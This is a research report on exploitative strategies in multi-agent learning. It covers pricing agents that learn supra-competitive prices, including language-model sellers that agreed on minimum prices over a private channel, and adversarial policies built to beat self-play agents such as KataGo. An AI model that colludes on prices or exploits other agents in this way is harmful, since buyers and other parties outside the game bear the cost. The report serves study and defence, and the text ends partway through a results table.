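# Constraining exploration of exploitative strategies in multi-agent and self-play training

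## What does a learning agent explore, and when is a strategy exploitative?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, set prices, control robots and write text. Some of the strategies these agents find score well at the expense of a competitor, a co-worker, or a customer who had no part in the training. A strategy is exploitative if it gains by making others worse off in a way that the agents' designers did not want. The related field of safe exploration offers methods for restricting what an agent may try while it learns. Researchers developed most of these methods to stop machines from crashing into things, and it is much less clear whether they can keep agents away from strategies that hurt others.

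### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a single agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The standard model of this process is the Markov decision process. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines it by the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. It isn't told how the environment works or where the rewards are, so it has to learn by trying actions.

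Many of the experiments on pricing use a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each one a guess at the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects. Suppose the old estimate was 5, the reward was 2, the highest entry for the new state is 10 and γ is 0.9. The bracket is 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 6, and with α at 0.1 the entry rises from 5 to 5.6.

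An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never learn about the others. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, compares such an agent to a newcomer who finds one route to the supermarket and always takes it, though there may be a shorter one. The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule. With ε set to 0.1, the agent takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random other action the remaining 10%. Another common remedy is to choose actions at random, giving every action some probability and more promising actions a higher one. Language models usually generate text this way, choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

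A learning agent can try new actions or use the best one it knows. Textbooks call this choice the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where "exploitation" means only using what the agent knows. In this report, an exploitative strategy is one that takes advantage of someone, and an agent may well find such a strategy while exploring.

### What changes when others are learning too

A Markov game extends the model to several agents, with rewards and the next state depending on what all of them do. For example, two petrol stations play a Markov game if they reset their prices every morning after looking at yesterday's prices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If everybody drives on the right, for instance, no single driver does better by switching to the left. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain equals the other's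 loss. In a general-sum game the total can vary, so two shops may both prosper at high prices or both suffer in a price war.

Self-play means training an agent against itself or earlier versions of itself, as when a chess program improves by playing thousands of games against last week's copy. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, credit self-play with superhuman performance in chess, Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. They also cite a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which hiders and seekers trained against each other and kept discovering new strategies in response to the other side's.

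Single-agent methods assume that the environment's rules don't change, which is no longer true when other agents are learning too. Q-learning's estimates, for example, provably converge to the correct values if the agent samples every state and action often enough, but the proof depends on this assumption. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues satisfy it by having every agent except the learner follow a fixed policy. When the others also learn, the best policy for each agent changes as theirs do. A petrol station that tries a price cut in its first week may win customers from a rival that does not react. By the tenth week the rival has learned to match every cut, so the same action loses money and the estimate from the first week, though accurate then, is now wrong.

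The second difficulty is that the result of a trial depends on what the other agents were doing at the time. If ten rivals each act at random 10% of the time, the chance that all ten are following their usual policy at a given step is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. In about two-thirds of trials, then, the agent sees the combined effect of its own action and at least one rival's random action. Scores are also hard to interpret. Anne and colleagues observe that in an adversarial problem, one side's result can improve because that side plays well or because the other plays badly.

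An agent's exploration can also affect what other agents learn. A random price cut becomes part of the data a rival learns from, and may alter how the rival prices for months. A robot training alone has no such effect, because nothing else in its environment is learning.

### Who can lose

Safe-exploration research has mostly focused on harm to the learner itself, such as a robot breaking its own arm or a shop trying a price below cost. The reward usually reflects this kind of harm, so the agent learns to avoid it, though perhaps only after it has happened.

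In a zero-sum game, a rival's loss is the learner's gain, so training pushes towards it. Partners, by contrast, can be harmed through neglect. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a simulated workshop in which agents share tools. An agent whose reward doesn't account for its co-workers carries a tool for its entire shift, long after it has finished using it, and the co-workers cannot complete their jobs.

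Third parties have the least protection, because they take no part in the game and their losses enter no agent's reward. Further learning by any of the agents won't correct the harm. Buyers in most pricing simulations are third parties in this sense, since they appear only as a formula that turns prices into sales. The sellers' rewards do fall when buyers decline to buy, but whatever the remaining buyers overpay counts as profit.

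This is why beating somebody at Go does not count as exploitation here. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, four games to one. Lee had agreed to play, knew the program would try to win, and received $170,000 for the match, as Plaat recounts. The designers wanted the program to win, the rules allow for Lee's defeat, and both sides had accepted that result as possible. But when two pricing agents settle on a supra-competitive price (one higher than ordinary one-off competition would produce), the buyers have not accepted that result, and a competitive market exists partly to protect them from it.

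A zero-sum game is therefore not exploitative in itself, and exploitation can occur in a general-sum game even when all the players do well, as when two sellers collude at the expense of buyers who are not players in the game.

### Does exploitation need intent, or only harm?

The pricing example is awkward because an exploitative strategy is one that the designers did not want, yet the firm that owns a pricing agent may be very happy with high prices. In debates about collusion, lawyers and economists have argued over whose wishes count and whether wishes matter at all.

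Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, applies only where competitors have agreed on something. Firms that watch one another and raise prices in step without agreeing to do so are engaged in tacit collusion, which is lawful. *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), describes how two federal appeals courts handled claims against hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of one suit, and the Supreme Court declined in April 2026 to review it. The Third Circuit later revived a similar suit against casino-hotels, holding that the allegations, which went beyond high prices, made a conspiracy plausible.

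Some scholars conclude that intent is indispensable and that, since a program has none, it must lie with people. Daniel Glad, speaking as head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, similarly said in *Old Crime, New Code* that intent "travels with the human decision" to feed a pricing system and rely on it. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) makes the stronger claim that strongly collusive pricing appears only when designers jointly choose their algorithms' settings with the aim of high prices, and that this is ordinary explicit collusion by the designers. If so, collusive harm would rarely occur without human intent. It would still do so wherever agents reached the same prices under settings that each firm had chosen independently.

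Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues instead that intent is neither sufficient nor necessary for an antitrust violation. The Supreme Court has held that even "pure malice" towards a rival does not by itself breach antitrust law, and good motives do not excuse an agreement that damages competition. On Sethi's account, courts leave tacit collusion alone for practical reasons: they cannot reliably tell it from independent reactions to the same market, and they could hardly forbid it without setting prices themselves. Algorithms weaken both reasons, because a court can run one in a simulated market, see whether it settles into rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts, and order the firm to use another. This is a proposal for how judges should interpret the statute, and many courts and scholars interpret it differently.

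Computer scientists rely less on agreements to define collusion, and some define it by its result. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use the word for outcomes in which agents earn more than at the Nash equilibrium at a third party's expense. Formally, the third party's welfare, summed over time with later periods discounted, must be lower along the path the agents follow than under the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The agents must also sustain that path by threatening to punish whoever leaves it, but the definition doesn't require intent.

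The punishment clause matters because buyers can be overcharged even when no seller threatens punishment. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, discusses a market with two sellers. One draws its prices from a fixed distribution chosen to keep prices up, and the other learns the best response. Both earn a sizeable fraction of monopoly revenue. Hartline argues that this is not collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and the second is doing just what a good pricing algorithm should. Sivachandran and Paleja's formal definition also excludes the case, because neither seller makes a threat. Hartline accepts, though, that a regulator who wants competitive prices would have to act against the first seller.

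Harm is the more useful test for designing training methods, because an engineer can compute W in a simulation but can't compute whether agents have reached an agreement. Intent still matters for deciding who should be held legally liable. A harm test needs a baseline, and agents that appear to collude can pass it. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), simulated sellers learned to set prices on a platform where they also competed through advertising. Under some conditions, they captured roughly 30% to 40% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought, yet consumers were better off than under full competition. These sellers would pass a test based on harm to consumers, though they might look suspicious under a test of intent.

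Finding harm does not establish its cause. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports a simulated market in which prices were above the competitive level but the agents showed no punishment response. The more likely explanation was that the grid's layout gave some producers market power, so restricting what those agents explore might not help their customers.

### Harm while learning and harm by what is learned

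"Safe" can mean that no agent commits a harmful act during training, or that the policy at the end of training is harmless. Plaat distinguishes the behaviour policy, which selects the agent's actions while it learns and sometimes explores, from the target policy, which the agent is learning. The two differ in Q-learning. Q-learning estimates each action's value as if the agent will take the best-looking action at every later step, so the estimates leave out any damage its later random actions will do.

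A learning agent can do harm during training even if its final policy is harmless. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulate two sellers who choose from a grid of evenly spaced prices. The grid begins slightly below the competitive price and ends the same distance above the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. When the sellers can react to each other's prices, the probability of a random choice at time t is exp(−βt), where β sets how fast exploration fades. This probability starts at 1, so the early prices are random, and random prices from this grid average halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price. If these sellers learned in a real market and eventually settled on the competitive price, their final policies would be harmless, but their early customers would have faced inflated prices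 while the sellers explored.

An agent can learn an exploitative strategy in a simulator without harming anyone until it is deployed. For example, two sellers could train against each other on simulated customers, then overcharge real ones from the first day their owners release them into a market. How often this would happen is uncertain, because a strategy learned against one partner may fail against another. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which Q-learning agents did not price collusively after training outside the environment where they were to operate. A shield, a component that blocks forbidden actions before the agent carries them out, can also delay harm, even if the market stays the same. The agent does no harm while the shield runs, but the harm begins when somebody switches it off, unless training has also changed which actions the policy selects.

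## How do pricing agents come to charge collusive prices?

Much of the research on learning agents that harm third parties goes back to an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated sellers, each run by a Q-learning program, set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of periods. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate, and were not told to cooperate, but they ended up charging far more than competing sellers would.

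Other studies have reproduced the high prices, but researchers disagree about the cause. Calvano and colleagues concluded that each seller had learned to punish the other for price cuts. Critics argue that the sellers stopped experimenting before they discovered that undercutting would be profitable. If the critics are right, limiting exploration could keep prices high instead of lowering them.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

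In each period both sellers choose a price at the same moment. A standard demand formula then gives the quantity that seller i sells:

qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [ Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

Here pᵢ is the seller's price and aᵢ is the quality of its product. Buyers can also buy nothing, and a₀ measures how attractive that is. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to buyers, so when μ is small, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses many customers. In the main experiment, both products had a quality of 2, a₀ was 0, μ was 0.25, and each unit cost 1 to make. A seller's profit was therefore (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

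With these numbers, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and each seller earns about 0.22 per period. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, each earns about 0.34, but each also has a reason to undercut. If both charge 1.93 and one drops to 1.65, its profit for that period rises to about 0.41 while the rival's falls to 0.19.

Each seller picks from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states and its Q-table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period it updates one entry using the Q-learning rule, with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95.

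Exploration fades on the same kind of schedule as in the simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice falls from about 67% after 100,000 periods to about 2% after a million, and eventually each seller always charges the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

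On average, the sellers captured 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought them. The figure stayed between 70% and 90% when the experimenters varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The sellers also began to gain from high prices long before they finished learning, so buyers in a real market would have overpaid during training as well as afterwards.

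### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the sellers might be bad at finding the most profitable price. Economists usually look for a reward-punishment scheme, in which sellers keep prices high and answer a cut with a price war. Such a scheme works if a seller would lose more in the war than it gains from the cut. In the example above, the seller that drops its price to 1.65 gains about 0.07, but a single period at competitive prices afterwards would cost it about 0.11.

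To look for a scheme of this kind, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had settled, then took control of one of them for a single period. They made it charge the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price, then handed control back to the program. In the next period the rival cut its price too, to about 1.54 in sessions that had settled at 1.78. The two prices then climbed back together, usually within five to seven periods. The seller that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off overall in more than 95% of cases.

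Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, and they had other evidence for it. The sellers that cut their prices most after a rival's cut also tended to earn the most. When the experimenters lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the extra profit fell to 16%. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also priced almost competitively. And after a very small forced cut, both sellers cut much further, which the experimenters thought hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to their earlier level.

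### What frozen sellers do

An October 2026 audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso), repeats the experiment and rejects this interpretation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then froze their tables so that their policies could not change during testing. They measured collusion by price, on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. The trained pairs averaged 0.668, a price of about 1.78. This agrees with the original result, because a price two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price earns about 86% of the extra profit.

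The forced price cut also had the same effect as before. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and the cut lost money in 92% of them. The auditors then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival again lowered its price, to about 1.51, and then both prices returned to their usual levels. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept, this doesn't refute the punishment reading by itself, because a rule of punishing every departure from the usual price would apply to increases too. Such a rule would be odd, though, and Epivent and Lambin knew of no human cartel that had used one.

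The auditors' explanation starts from the sellers' short memory. Once the tables are frozen, the last two prices determine the next two, so the market follows a fixed route through the 225 states until it settles in one state or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting state led to the same final state or cycle. Prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut isn't evidence that the sellers were responding to the cut. Calvano and colleagues had noticed this pattern in 92% of their own sessions and took it as a sign that the sellers reliably restarted cooperation.

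This does not explain why prices so often fall to low levels before they recover. One possible reason is that the sellers learned how to respond in many of the unusual states early on, when the rival was choosing at random. The best reply to a rival that picks at random from these 15 prices is a little under 1.60, and many entries may still reflect that period. If so, the apparent price war is a remnant of early training. Neither team tested this directly.

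The audit's most damaging result is that undercutting can pay if the seller also plans its later prices. In the forced-cut test, the seller returns to its own table after one period and joins the price war. The auditors instead froze the partner's table and solved exactly for the seller's best plan across all periods, an ordinary single-agent problem with 225 states. This plan raised profits by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. When the auditors retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain was smaller but still substantial, at 10.4%.

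Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, and that even a clever opponent could gain very little against the trained sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reconcile the two results by arguing that the earlier check covered only one-step changes in the states that the sellers normally visit, and that a competitor planning further ahead can leave those states and earn more in others. If they are right, the punishment deters a brief price cut but would not deter a competent competitor.

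The sellers' learned strategies worked only with the partners they had trained with. When the auditors matched frozen sellers with sellers from other training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price drop from about 1.78 to about 1.53. The auditors also tested the 2,048 trained sellers against a scripted rival that kept its price high until the seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it.

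The prices are still high and still harm buyers. Matching sellers with new partners doesn't protect buyers for long if the sellers keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with strangers and let them keep learning, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% and then rose again, and the sellers settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. A firm that trained its seller in a simulator might therefore charge fairly competitive prices at first, then relearn high ones with real customers.

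### High prices without punishment

If punishment does not hold prices up, something else must stop the sellers from undercutting each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the high prices to the way exploration fades. As random choices become rare, the sellers visit fewer states and most of the table stops changing, so they don't discover profitable plans that run through the neglected states. If this is right, a finer price grid should weaken collusion, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. When the auditors went from 15 prices to 200 with the same training time, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

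In simulations by Abada and Lambin (2023), traders that operate batteries quickly learned decisions that looked collusive. The paper similarly attributes this to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. It also shows that a regulator could steer the market to socially desirable outcomes by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening while the traders were still learning.

In the original experiment, however, Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be slightly higher when exploration faded more slowly, so "too little exploration" is too simple a description. More random trials early on did not make the sellers competitive. But exploration always faded to nothing in the end, so the result doesn't show what sellers would do if they never stopped experimenting.

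**Learning only from the price charged.** A Q-learning seller that charges 1.70 learns what 1.70 earned, but not what 1.60 would have earned in the same period. If it tried 1.60 only when its rival's price was also low, its estimate for 1.60 will be too low, and it may never try 1.60 again to correct it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared this kind of learning with a version that also calculates what every other price would have earned and updates all the estimates. When sellers gave no weight to future profits, updating every price led to competitive prices, while updating only the price charged could lead to prices close to monopoly levels. Punishment can't explain the difference, because these sellers don't take future price wars into account.

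A seller needs some knowledge of demand to work out what an untried price would have earned. Even a little knowledge may help. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), by the same three economists, reports that prices changed significantly when simple economic reasoning was built into the limited updates.

The original sellers also updated only the value of the price they charged, yet they priced almost competitively when future profits counted for little. Other details of the design must therefore matter too, probably including the table's starting values. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues set these values very high and switched random choices off. Every price a seller tried then earned less than the table predicted, so the seller moved on to another and explored without any randomness. These sellers learned to collude almost perfectly. In *Algorithmic Collusion*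 (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that learning sellers sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. They call such collusion spurious and study how the rate and type of exploration produce it. They still regard the collusion in the 2020 experiment as genuine, which the audit disputes.

Correlated estimation errors can keep prices high even when neither seller threatens to punish undercutting. Banchio and Mantegazza studied Q-learners that chose between cooperating and defecting, with no memory of earlier rounds. In pricing terms, suppose both sellers mostly charge the high price in the same periods and the low price in the same periods. Each seller then mostly sees what it earns when both prices are high or both are low, so the high price looks better. It has little data on what a low price earns against a high one, which is what would lead it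 to undercut. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) reports that the effect appears when learning is slow enough and can vanish under other learning rates.

**Demand estimates that leave out competitors' prices**

Baek and colleagues doubt that many firms use Q-learning, since it is slow to train and simpler methods outperform it. They study a more common procedure, in which a firm fits a line to its own past prices and sales, leaving out competitors' prices. The firm charges the price that the line predicts will earn the most, and repeats this as new sales come in.

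Suppose, for example, that two sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. The competitive price is 3.33 and the monopoly price is 5. If the two prices have always moved together, a seller that fits a line to its own prices and sales will estimate demand as 10 − price, for which the most profitable price is 5. Both sellers then charge the monopoly price without threatening each other or even looking at each other's prices.

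In the model of Baek and colleagues, firms first try random prices independently and then follow the fitted line. If all the firms explore similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, their later adjustments go in the same direction, their prices become correlated, and they finish above the Nash price. The paper derives the final price for firms that all explore around the same average, in the limit of very little random variation and a very long run. If that average is between the Nash and monopoly prices, prices stay where they started. If it is below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, they end at the monopoly price. The effect persisted in simulations that used demand estimates from the rental housing market around Boston.

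*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who also ignore their rivals but keep adding small random changes to their prices. When these changes shrank over time on a standard schedule, some identical simulated markets ended near the competitive price and others near the collusive one. When the changes did not shrink, prices converged to the competitive level. Lasting independent variation keeps the sellers' prices from moving together, so each seller can estimate how its own price affects sales.

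Permanent experimentation costs sellers revenue, so they have a reason to stop. They also have a reason to account for rivals' prices, because doing so earns a seller more in Wu and Zeevi's markets. If every seller does this, prices become competitive again. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals is not a reliable route to collusion, whereas Baek and colleagues find that high prices arise under many starting conditions. The two papers differ mainly in whether exploration continues, and I do not expect one answer to hold for every firm.

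These accounts are a problem for efforts to prevent collusion by restricting what sellers try. A rule against loss-making experiments would block many of the price cuts from which sellers might learn that undercutting is profitable. This doesn't settle whether a constraint could forbid the high price itself.

### Language models as sellers

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to set prices. These models had already been trained on large collections of text, and they adapted during the game by reading a record of earlier prices and profits. The experiments therefore show what strategies such models bring to a market, but provide little evidence about how exploration produces those strategies.

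In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set both sellers' prices for 300 periods in the two-seller market described above. Each seller was instructed to maximise its long-run profit and could not contact the other. Prices rose above the Nash level within this short time, and the result held in later tests with GPT-5.2.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version told the model to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. Another encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both produced high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. Under the first version, the sellers' written plans also mentioned avoiding price wars more often. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in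 the games and replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Avoiding retaliation therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though the measured effect is small.

Communication makes collusion more explicit. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. Matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, since sellers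 with equal costs would also charge equal prices under competition.

Most of these experiments use several copies of one model, while real competitors may use models from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four inexpensive models in markets with four sellers. The prompts did not mention undercutting or coordination. Lee ran each type of market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. An index of 1 means the sellers earned the full monopoly profit.

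| Sellers in the market | Average profit index | Average price | Runs with stable prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
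| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

With four GPT sellers, prices in most runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, which hurt both the sellers and the buyers. The low index for these sellers therefore does not mean that customers got a good deal, and a regulator who looked only at profits would miss the harm to buyers.

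Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one of each model came closest to competition. Its index was significantly lower than the single-model average when Lee tested it alone, but not after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

In every run, each Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and each Claude seller at 2.50 before seeing any market data, so the models did not learn these prices from the market. Both then cut their prices quickly and almost stopped adjusting them after about 30 periods. From then on, when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price only about a fifth of the time. Prices stayed high with very little retaliation. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high, while its rivals charged a few cents less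 and earned more. These were the cheapest models from each company, with reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

### Evidence from real markets

In the best-known field study, Assad and co-authors compared petrol stations in Germany before and after they adopted pricing software. According to the summary in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted the software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. If the software had merely helped each station understand its own customers, a lone adopter should have gained as well. The pattern suggests that the interaction between the programs raised margins.

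The increase took about two years. This is hard to reconcile with the original simulations, because German stations changed prices about once an hour and a million hourly periods would last more than a century. Frick therefore tested a faster learning method, which updates its estimates for similar prices together and explores more where it is less certain. Some pairs of sellers using this method reached stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at one period per hour. In 36% of cases, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. The audited sellers also passed this test, so it can't rule out that a longer plan would be profitable. Six years is still longer than the German stations needed, although they may have used simpler software like the kind Baek and colleagues describe.

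Evidence from other markets also suggests this but is less specific. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and co-authors, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Lee cites Musolff, who found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay, who show that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology, so higher prices after adoption need not mean that two programs have learned to collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that sales records can't show whether programs have colluded, because they contain only the prices that sellers charged. A simulated market of the kind Sethi proposes for courts could show how the programs would respond to a price cut that nobody has tried.

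## How do adversarial policies arise in self-play, and can training remove them?

The pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited kept prices high only with the partners they had trained with. Agents that train by self-play in competitive games have a similar weakness. They learn to beat the opponents they meet in training, but an unfamiliar opponent may beat them easily, even one that plays badly by any other standard. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to exploit this weakness in one particular agent.

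Adversarial policies complicate any plan to stop learning agents from trying harmful strategies, because an agent that has never faced an exploit may not respond well to one.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

In a two-player zero-sum game, researchers measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against an agent than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because it loses a point every round to an opponent that always plays paper. An agent that picks each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can gain against it on average. When both players choose this way, they are playing the game's Nash equilibrium. In any two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of a Nash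 equilibrium has zero exploitability.

Self-play should therefore produce robust agents if it reaches an equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised versions of self-play provably reach one. In one such version, the agent responds to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without settling. If it responds to the whole history instead, the overall frequency of each move approaches a third.

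But the proof assumes that the agent finds an exact best response every time. This is easy in a game with three moves but infeasible in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. A real program encounters only a tiny fraction of them, and its own play largely determines which ones. The two copies therefore don't learn to counter a strategy that neither of them tries.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to games with more than two agents. At the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, neither agent can gain by changing its policy, so neither can hurt its opponent by doing so. With three agents, one can change its policy, gain nothing, and still badly hurt another's result.

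### From hide-and-seek to simulated athletes

Self-play finds many exploits without help. In a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), some strategies exploited the simulated physics. Although the designers had not planned for it, seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box in place before the seekers could use one. Self-play can repair a weakness in this way only if one side finds it during training.

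*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) looked for such weaknesses in simulated humanoids that had learned through self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks or run past a blocker. The researchers froze these policies and trained new opponents solely to beat them. In the running game, the new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in positions that the runner had not met in training, and the runner stumbled. The runner did much better against this blocker when it could not see the blocker's position.

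These victims were poor athletes by human standards, so the result might have applied only to weak agents. Wang and colleagues tried the same approach on a program far better than any human at its task.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo, which learned by self-play, was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions, each of which counts as one "visit". Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker against it. The attacker could query the copy for its reply in any position, but had no access to its internal workings. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It began with random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before the strongest one.

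The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a simple shield, a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. With this rule, KataGo played about as well as before, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

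Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the shielded program, which exposed a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and can let an opponent capture the whole group. The second attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With the shield off, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

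The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Some researchers had expected such cycles, like those in rock-paper-scissors, to fade in games like Go as players improved. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

People can also learn the exploit. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

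### Three attempts at a defence

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why KataGo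 misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often these attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
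| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Unrelated to rings | 512 | 91% |
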